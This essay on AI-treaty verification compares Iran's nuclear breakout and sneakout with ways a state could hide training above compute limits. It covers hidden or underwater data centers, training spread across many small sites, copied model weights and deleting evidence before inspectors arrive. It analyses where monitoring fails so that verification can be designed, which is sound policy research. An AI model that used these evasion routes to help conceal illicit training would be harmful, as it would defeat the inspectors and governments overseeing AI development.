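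### "Cannot verify" and "has diverted"

In its November 2026 report, the IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency has not been able to check the material, so it has not found any uranium missing. As Gulf News' *New satellite images show Iran expanding fortified underground site near Natanz* (2026) points out, failing to verify the material does not establish that Iran has put it to weapons use.

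The distinction also matters in law. Iran's safeguards agreement allows the Board to report Iran to the Security Council when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, so inspectors do not have to prove a diversion first. If they had to, a state could avoid being reported by keeping them out.

The Board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The report was based on the June 2025 finding about uranium traces at old undeclared sites such as Turquzabad, not on an accusation that Iran had diverted the 440.9 kg. The Board had put off the report in June 2025, and again that September, to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK Government (2026). The report is unlikely to lead to new penalties because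 China and Russia are not expected to support any, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026).

At the Board's next meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*. They complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only Bushehr, the undamaged power plant. The four governments cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the other sites.

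Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also claimed that the request to visit damaged plants was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. The claim is convenient for Iran, but the worry behind it has some basis. A report on which halls survived would help anyone planning another strike, and Israel had attacked a day after the Board's finding in 2025. As in 2020, the refusal is hard to interpret. Grossi has proposed gradual, technical steps that would not have to wait for a political settlement, but Iran has not accepted them.

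### The mixed route

The 2015 debate mostly treated breakout and sneakout as alternatives. Heinonen had raised the possibility of combining them, with a small hidden plant finishing the enrichment of uranium from a declared one, but the IAEA was then counting the uranium.

Iran's most valuable material, its uranium enriched to 60%, has not been measured since June 2025, so nobody can detect a theft from the stock. This uranium is also far more enriched than the material Heinonen had in mind. Nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done, so a plant that finished the enrichment could be much smaller than one that started with natural uranium, and it would need far less time.

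The supply controls that Nephew relied on would also help less. A program that starts from the existing stock needs no new mine, mill or conversion plant. It needs centrifuges and a hall, and inspectors lost count of the centrifuges in 2021 and 2022, so the ones it needs may already exist. Losing track of both the stock and the centrifuges is therefore worse than losing track of either one.

Outsiders also can no longer calculate a breakout time in the old way. For a hidden plant fed from the 60% stock, they would have an old figure for the uranium and none for the plant's capacity.

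If inspectors return, they will have to account for nearly all of the 440.9 kg stock. That could be enough for ten weapons, at about 44 kg each, so even if inspectors found nine tenths of it, the missing tenth could be enough for one. Iran might really have lost that much to bomb damage, and the agency would have great difficulty telling such a loss from a diversion.

None of this shows that Iran has taken the mixed route. Albright and his colleagues judged in November 2025 that Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium or make centrifuges to any significant extent. The strikes had also destroyed its facilities for making the uranium metal that a bomb would need. Moving the stock would risk detection, because American and Israeli intelligence services watch the tunnels and the United States has offered $20 million for information about the program. But two of the leading suspicions about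 Iran involve the mixed route. One is that uranium is moving toward the Isfahan plant, and the other is that Pickaxe will enrich the 60% stock.

### What each camp can claim

Supporters of the deal can point out that Iran kept to its main limits while the United States remained in it, and that breakout time fell from a year to weeks only after the American withdrawal. The Isfahan plant became known after Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which fits Acton's view that sneakout was more likely without a deal. This is the best evidence for his comparison, but sabotage, assassinations and sanctions also changed Iran's incentives after 2018, and any of them might have pushed it to build underground.

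The deal's fragility is harder for its supporters to defend. Nearly all the monitoring that Acton and Nephew praised depended on Iran's continued consent, which Iran withdrew in a single day. Iran had also kept its centrifuges and expertise, as critics had complained, so it could rebuild quickly.

Gambill's warning about penalties has held up well. Iran passed the uranium cap in July 2019, but Britain, France and Germany did not start the return of UN sanctions, the deal's main punishment, until August 2025. They tolerated six years of open breaches, including enrichment to 60%, partly because the United States had left the deal first, which made it awkward to punish Iran for leaving in stages. Smaller penalties might have been easier to use.

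There is no public evidence that Iran made bomb material in a secret plant while the deal was in force, which was what critics feared most. That is mildly reassuring, though inspectors had only a few years to use the deal's search powers.

Those who favored military action can claim the largest physical setback to Iran's enrichment. Trump said in November 2026 that he would strike again because it was "the only answer" in the long term. But before the bombing, the agency could state Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% to within a fraction of a kilogram. The bombing ended inspections at the enrichment plants, and governments that want to destroy or remove that uranium now have to find it first.

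## What would breakout and sneakout mean under an AI agreement?

No international agreement limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Researchers can study the Iran nuclear deal and what happened under it, but for AI they have only draft agreements and some early diplomacy.

The United States and China agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation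 and competition*). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

None of this limits training. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the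 two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, with AI chips and export controls still in dispute.

### What an agreement would limit

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips, which adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions, is called inference, and the same chips can do both training and inference. The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Runs that use more compute have generally produced more capable models.

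Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have written out a full draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would do much of what the IAEA does for nuclear material. These are the main limits:

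| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with monitoring, if American and Chinese inspectors on site approve |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

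An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and register them. The register would be the baseline for all later checks, as the first count of rotor tubes was in Iran.

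The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that much compute to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### The same two routes under other names

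*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, treats undeclared computing as two problems. Inspectors would need to account for all the work done in known data centers. They would also need to establish that nobody had a hidden data center, or a large number of chips scattered across many places. Unaccounted work in a known data center corresponds to breakout in the Iran debate, and a hidden data center to sneakout.

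Breakout is an imperfect match for cheating in a known data center, because a state breaking out accepts that others will soon see what it is doing, while a cheat in a known data center might hope to stay unnoticed. The cheat could run a forbidden training job on chips it claims to be using to answer customers' questions, or declare a large run as a small one. Covert training, meaning forbidden training that the violator conceals, can therefore happen at declared sites as well as undeclared ones.

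Disguise is also more likely to work than it was at Natanz. Inspectors there could weigh uranium and take samples, but a training run leaves no particles. Baker and colleagues describe security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and power sensors that could reveal what a data center is doing. They expect that determined states could defeat these tools until researchers have done much more work on them. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

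Even perfect monitoring of declared sites would not detect sneakout. The cameras at Natanz, for example, could not show activity at other sites. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose devices that could verify how much compute and data went into a training run, but they acknowledge that installing these in selected data centers would reveal nothing about activity elsewhere.

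Creepout is also possible. The MIRI draft forbids owners from splitting up a large cluster to avoid registration, and it treats chips as one cluster if they are close together or work on the same task. But inspectors might find a university with 20 unregistered chips, then a company with 24. Neither case would justify ending an agreement between the United States and China, and governments could get used to such cases, as Gambill feared they would with Iran's uranium.

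### How long would an AI breakout take?

The calculation resembles the one for centrifuges:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40%)

The 40% is utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At that utilization, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft, would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

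| Size of run | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

As with the IR-1 centrifuge, people can disagree about each machine's rating. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, while the formula above gives 18 days and five years. Their times are shorter because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, the 145-day run would take about 58 days, and an agreement that used the slower rating would overstate its warning time by a factor of two and a half.

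Like breakout time for uranium, this figure is a minimum, because it covers only the training run itself. A company that already trains large models has the data, code and staff, so it could begin almost at once. A new secret project would first have to obtain chips and a place to house them, which could take much longer than the training and might expose the project. Most projects also need smaller experiments before the main run, and some large runs fail.

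### What happens as training gets cheaper

The enrichment work needed for one bomb has not changed since 2015, but the number of operations needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods.

Scher and colleagues use a rate from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, at which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could match the 5×10²⁶ FLOP run with a ninth of the compute. If the factor were six, the developer would need only one thirty-sixth.

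| | FLOP needed | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5×10²⁶ | 145 days | 4 years |
| After two years at 3× a year | 5.6×10²⁵ | 16 days | 5 months |
| After two years at 6× a year | 1.4×10²⁵ | 4 days | 40 days |

The right-hand column matters most for sneakout. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is poorly suited to a job that takes four years, because others would have that long to find it. If the job takes 40 days, the site may finish before anyone notices.

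It is hard to say which rate an agreement should assume. The threefold rate is an average over years of uneven progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress. They worry that another such jump might come with little warning, and that a different approach to AI might need far less compute. AI systems that help with AI research could also make compute needs fall faster.

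An agreement could also slow progress. The threefold rate comes from a period when researchers could publish freely and test their ideas on ever larger clusters. The MIRI draft would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would steadily lose its effect. They may be right, though the ban would be hard to verify because a few people can do research with a small number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) leaves open how much such a ban would slow the trend. A planner would be wise to check whether an agreement still works at the faster rate.

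Any fixed FLOP limit would weaken as algorithms improved, even if everyone obeyed it. After two years of threefold annual progress, a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve about as much as a run of 9×10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Sixteen unregistered H100s, which by the MIRI figures would initially need two years to reach the banned level, could then get the same result in less than three months. The draft therefore allows the limits to be lowered. The head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. The parties to an AI agreement would have to keep renegotiating its central limit, whereas the JCPOA's negotiators could set a number of centrifuges for ten years.

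### Why breakout may matter more than it did for Iran

The JCPOA slowed breakout at Iran's declared sites by putting most of the country's centrifuges into storage and limiting its enriched uranium. An AI agreement that let data centers keep running would leave nearly all the computing capacity in place.

A data center could also change purpose faster than an enrichment plant. A cluster used to answer questions in the morning could be training a model by the evening if the connections between its chips are fast enough. Training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange data constantly, so several proposals would restrict those connections.

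If detection and a formal decision took four weeks in all, the most Heinonen allowed for the IAEA and its Board, governments would have about four months left to respond to the 145-day run. After two years of threefold annual progress, the run would take 16 days and finish before the decision was made. Inspectors who lived at the data centers might notice a violation within hours, but their governments would not necessarily decide any faster.

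Scher and colleagues raise this objection against their own plan. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if all AI chips and the factories that make them were dismantled. They instead leave existing chips in use so that people can keep the benefits of current AI, and rely on good verification and a firm willingness to enforce the rules. Their draft would lengthen breakout time a little by letting the governing council cap chip production. It would also concentrate chips in fewer places, where other countries could watch them and, if necessary, disable them. But most of its protection depends on countries responding faster than they had to under the JCPOA.

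Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, because inspectors can check each chip and somebody can always cut the power. But they do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance, or what would follow a violation. Cutting the power works against a rogue company, but a government violating the agreement at a site it controls can order the inspectors out and leave the power on.

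Force would be a much less credible response than it was against Iran, because both of the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. If China broke out, the obvious response would be for the United States to start training too, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. The prospect of a renewed race could deter breakout, since the violator might gain only a few weeks, but this would not reassure anyone who thinks the race itself is the danger.

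These considerations make breakout attractive for short runs and sneakout for long ones. A state that needs five months on its largest cluster would have to expect its rivals to respond before it finished, so it has a reason to hide. If it needs only four days, secrecy gains it little. Runs are getting shorter, so an agreement that depended on finding hidden sites could be focused on the wrong threat within a few years. Neglecting hidden sites could also be a mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other controls do.

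### A copied model as enriched feedstock

Like Iran's low-enriched uranium, a trained model stores work that has already been done. Someone who continues training it does not have to repeat the computing that produced it, so the MIRI draft sets a limit ten times lower for older models than for new ones.

Starting from an existing model could save a lot of time. Suppose a state has a model trained with 4×10²⁶ FLOP and wants the equivalent of a 5×10²⁶ FLOP run. If the new training simply adds to the old, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine and a half months, instead of four years from scratch. This may overstate the saving, because a model trained in stages may not turn out as well as one trained in a single planned run. The calculation has the same form as the one for a secret enrichment plant that starts with 3.67% uranium.

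Protecting this kind of stock would be much harder. If Iran had taken 200 kg of low-enriched uranium from Natanz in 2016, inspectors would have found 200 kg missing. A model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so inspectors could check a declared data center every day and still not know whether a copy had left. One copy could supply any number of hidden sites. Aarne and Petrie suggest that sensitive data centers could be cut off from outside networks, with only short statements of compliance allowed out. That would help against thieves, but a government could still have its own staff carry a copy out on a disk.

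Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. Nobody can cap copies of those weights the way the JCPOA capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, because anyone may have downloaded them.

The draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. By its own figures, a cluster of that size would take about 73 days to do 10²³ FLOP of further training, the level at which the ban on modifying older models begins. A small laboratory could therefore break the ban on equipment that inspectors had no reason to visit. Lowering the limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possibility, would only double the time.

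### What is the equivalent of one bomb?

In the Iran debate, people agreed that a breakout would end with Iran having enough uranium for a bomb. Estimates of that amount differed only about threefold, and physics roughly determined what it was.

Nobody can specify a comparable amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and only four set a level of compute at which training becomes illegal. The MIRI draft sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. A violator using the same 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, 10²⁵ in three days, and 10²⁷ in nine and a half months.

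The four limits reflect different views about how capable AI may safely become and how much margin to leave, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. The MIRI limit is deliberately below the level its drafters thought dangerous with 2025 methods, so a state that slightly exceeded it would break the agreement without necessarily gaining a dangerous model. Under a limit of 10²⁷, a state might obtain such a model legally. Baker and colleagues similarly note that verifying a limit on compute does not establish that the limit achieves its purpose.

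An accusation of cheating would be harder to act on under an AI agreement than in Iran's case. When Iran enriched uranium to 60%, other governments could state how much further it had to go. If inspectors found that a country had trained a model with 3×10²⁴ FLOP, its rivals would know it had broken the rule. But they would have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous, and the violator might not hand it over.

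## Could a hidden data center be found and inspected?

A data center large enough to train a leading AI model uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, which is hard to find partly because it uses so little. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts (MW) alone, and about 150 MW with their servers and network equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 MW for every 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about 100 MW for the same number of chips. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which the operator has to remove day and night.

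A hidden data center needs substations or its own power plant, and a lot of cooling equipment, much of which is usually outdoors. Satellites can photograph all of this, but an analyst still has to recognize what the photographs show.

### What satellites have shown

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studies two very large sites in ordinary satellite photographs. When each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, an analyst can pick out substations, rows of backup generators, gas turbines and the large circular fans of cooling towers. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is more likely to be a warehouse.

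The first site was at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in October 2024. Photographs confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something different by the phrase, but the photographs still let outsiders check the claim instead of taking it on trust.

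The earliest photograph is the most instructive for anyone looking for a hidden site. It was taken in May 2024, before the announcement, and shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, with nothing to indicate that the site would hold AI chips.

The second site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published the planned capacity of two substations there. A third looked about as large as the one rated at 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's later figures. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered only 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite photograph from October showed 12.

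Estimates of the site's total power were much rougher. The research group Epoch AI's method, which uses the number and type of cooling units, gave 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, against a published figure of 300 MW. By Teague and colleagues' ratio, the 300 MW gap between the low and high estimates would power 200,000 H100s. Photographs could therefore show that Colossus existed, but not whether it held 100,000 more chips than its owner admitted.

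People already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look like other buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite monitoring as feasible within a year, but says photographs probably can't distinguish AI data centers from others. It suggests cooling equipment as the best clue that a building is a data center at all.

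Infrared images might help, since a data center in constant use may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution. The Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centers as a subject for future research, so the method is promising but untested. Intelligence services also have ways of detecting underground construction, which could reveal a buried site while workers were still digging.

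A data center's size affects its chances of being found more than any of these techniques does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. The estimate is probably too low, particularly for China, but an intelligence service could examine a list of that length one site at a time. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents belongs to a much larger group of about 1,300 to 30,000 data centers. Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses also have a steady demand for power on that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing in such a site's power use that would let an outside observer distinguish it. Utility records could help, but a government running a secret program is unlikely to let its utilities cooperate.

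This limit will become more serious as training requires fewer chips. At the threefold annual rate used earlier, a training run that requires 100,000 chips now would require 1,000 in a little over four years. Satellites may improve by then, but they would have to detect a building that uses a hundredth of the power.

### Data centers under the sea

A data center on the seabed would be invisible to cameras, and the water would carry off its heat. Small ones already exist. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan. Microsoft's capsule used 240 kilowatts, so a 150 MW cluster would need more than 600 times as much power.

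Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, and whether other states would notice. They found that power and cooling were manageable and that repairs were the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians fix many network faults by hand. Teague and colleagues think only a state with ample resources could do this, and only if it cared more about secrecy than about cost or delay.

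If a state did manage to run a cluster underwater, it would be hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that its heat would usually change the temperature of the sea surface by less than the natural variation, except in shallow, calm water. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which an underwater microphone could pick up from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would generally have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so inspectors would probably need a sonar survey to identify the source. Teague and colleagues say an agreement would have to provide for such surveys explicitly.

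Construction is much easier to see. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure-resistant hull, and they build them in large, well-known shipyards. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify ships that stop. Frequent repairs would also keep bringing vessels back to the same spot. But there would be no such warning if a state laid the cable before monitoring began.

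These calculations are rough. The estimated sound level, for example, could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction, a factor of about 30 in acoustic power. But the conclusion does not depend on much precision. Teague and colleagues judge a violation less likely on the seabed than at an underground site or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Those sites might be easier to detect once running, but they would be easier to build without attracting attention, and technicians could reach the machines.

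That verdict is reassuring mainly about the route that few cheats would choose. Teague and colleagues did not make similar calculations for sites on land, which could be hard to assess. Analysts have six years of radar images of the Iranian tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain and still cannot tell what is inside.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might also train a model without a large site. Newer training methods let each location train its own copy of the model for a while and then exchange compressed updates with the others over an ordinary internet connection. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a computer simulation to estimate what this would cost if every location stayed within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The simulation allows the violator up to two years for each run.

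| Size of run (FLOP) | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Well-planned run at one site that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10²⁴ |
| 3.8×10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10²⁵ |

The last column shows what the violator loses. Many separate copies of a model drift apart during training, and small sites can hold only small models, which benefit less and less from additional computing. Going from the second row to the fourth multiplies the cost by about 120 but the useful result by only a little over three. Spreading out the work is therefore a cheap way to evade a strict limit such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, but it becomes very expensive if the limit is loose.

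The lower rows are also the least certain. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman describes trained a model called Covenant-72B using 4.8×10²³ FLOP. The simulation's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the bottom row extends them to thousands of sites. Rahman is confident that the method can exceed existing and proposed limits, but much less confident in the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP.

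No single site in such a network would stand out by its heat or electricity use. Rahman rates monitoring internet traffic as having very low effectiveness against any violator. The network's size makes it vulnerable, because somebody has to buy, install and maintain equipment at dozens or thousands of sites, and auditors may notice the spending. Rahman rates short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both states and private groups.

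MIRI responded by changing its draft. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original rule counted only computing speed, while the new one also requires owners to register any cluster with more fast memory than 16 H100s have. MIRI expects the change to nearly double a violator's costs and force the violator to use five times as many sites. Rahman gives the same figure for sites but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

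MIRI adds that a violator would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet. Rahman's figures support this only for the largest runs. Five times 34 sites is 170, and a government could probably find enough trusted technicians for that many.

### The people who would know

The first public description of Natanz came from an Iranian opposition group. Proposals for AI agreements also rely heavily on people to report hidden sites, partly because this needs no new technology.

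Baker and colleagues counted the contributors developers listed for three models. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out many of the people who would know about a hidden data center, such as builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers and accountants.

Having many people who know about a violation helps inspectors only if a reasonable share of them might talk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 287 people know and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. If careful vetting reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to 25%. A government can vet its staff, watch them and tell each of them very little, so the chance for a secret state program may be closer to 25%.

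The proposals differ in how much they expect from insiders. Scher and colleagues hope that people in a secret project will report it because they fear superintelligence themselves, and that this possibility will deter governments from starting such a project. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but rates them low against states, because a program run by one country cannot easily reach or protect people in another. Since an engineer who exposes a secret government project is in practice a defector, Baker and colleagues include asylum as well as money among the possible incentives.

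Like Rahman, Baker and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that their information leads to. Because rewards can tempt people to make false accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only for reports that investigators had independently confirmed.

They also proposed a way for closely watched employees to report what they know. A government would have to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the inspectors had secured. All of them would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Inspectors could show them parts of their employer's declarations and ask whether these matched what they knew. A government might leave the staff of a secret project off the list of employees, but inspectors could check the list against published research and normal staffing levels. Some of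 the largest suppliers employ about 100,000 people, too many for every worker to visit, so inspectors would have to select the most relevant ones.

Interviews can also expose what people mean to hide, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes research into better lie detection, for use on high-risk researchers and on officials likely to know about secret projects. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they do not recommend developing it because governments could so easily abuse it. Their caution seems right, since a government could use such a tool to find whistleblowers, who are a more promising source of information than interviews.

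*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one or chip owners willing to supply one. A government could do this at home, but if American agents tried it in China, or Chinese agents in the United States, the host would probably treat it as espionage.

National intelligence services would keep looking for hidden data centers whatever the agreement said. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these services, as it did at Turquzabad. They suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would have a strong reason to expose the other.

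All these methods would weaken if AI systems took over more of AI research, because fewer people would know about a secret run. Baker and colleagues expect that humans would still build and maintain the data centers and give the orders. They also mention that AI systems could be trained to report violations. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

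### What would an inspector find?

Even if a defector or a satellite led inspectors to the right building, they might find no trace of a finished training run. Its data, records and model are all files, which the operator can delete or send elsewhere within hours. Inspectors at a nuclear site could take samples, because uranium can remain detectable for years.

Substations, cooling equipment and a hall laid out for thousands of chips are hard to remove quickly, and older satellite photographs may show the layout of the foundations. These would be strong evidence that a large data center had been there, but they would not show what it had computed. The chips are better evidence while they remain. An operator could remove a few dozen within a day, but moving 100,000 with their cables and switches would take a long time and many trucks.

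How much inspectors would have to prove depends on how the parties write the rules. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster above the limit is illegal if its owner has not registered it, whatever the chips are doing. Inspectors who found 1,000 unregistered H100s would only have to count them to prove a violation. The JCPOA's procurement channel had the same advantage.

The rule does not help in the same way with a network of small sites, since each one may be legal on its own. Inspectors would have to show that a room with 16 chips was working with other rooms, and the owner could deny it. MIRI expects that an inspection might find evidence linking one site to the rest and so expose the whole operation. Rahman agrees that this could happen but warns that a regulator might not be able to prove the link. Some newer training methods also keep running when a few sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends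 that inspectors coordinate their visits to all the suspected sites.

People who worked on a training run would remember it after the files were gone. The owner of a finished model might also expose it by using it. Unexpected scientific, economic or military progress could be a sign of forbidden AI, but Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders might notice too late or be unable to tell such progress from the results of legal work.

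### Twenty-four days or a few hours

A delay like the JCPOA's 24 days would do far more damage in an AI agreement, because AI training, like a computer simulation of a bomb, leaves no traces that inspectors could detect by taking samples.

The violation could also continue while diplomats argued. By the formula used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 8×10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days, 80 times the amount the MIRI draft would ban. By the time inspectors arrived, the run might have finished and the model might be somewhere else.

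The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows much faster access. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory where it suspects a violation. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival. With the shortest notice, the state has at most five days before inspectors enter the site. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors may check vehicles on their way out.

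These rules suit chemical weapons better than AI. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not private cars or people on foot, and a person could easily carry out a disk. The convention also lets the inspected state protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still look for nerve gas when the computers are logged off, but in a data center they need to examine the computers themselves.

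Five days would still be a large improvement on 24. The operator would have very little time to empty a hall of 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have a good chance of proving that an unregistered cluster existed. But the cluster could perform about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP in those five days, and the operator would have ample time to delete the files. Faster access would therefore help inspectors prove illegal ownership much more than it would help them prove illegal training.

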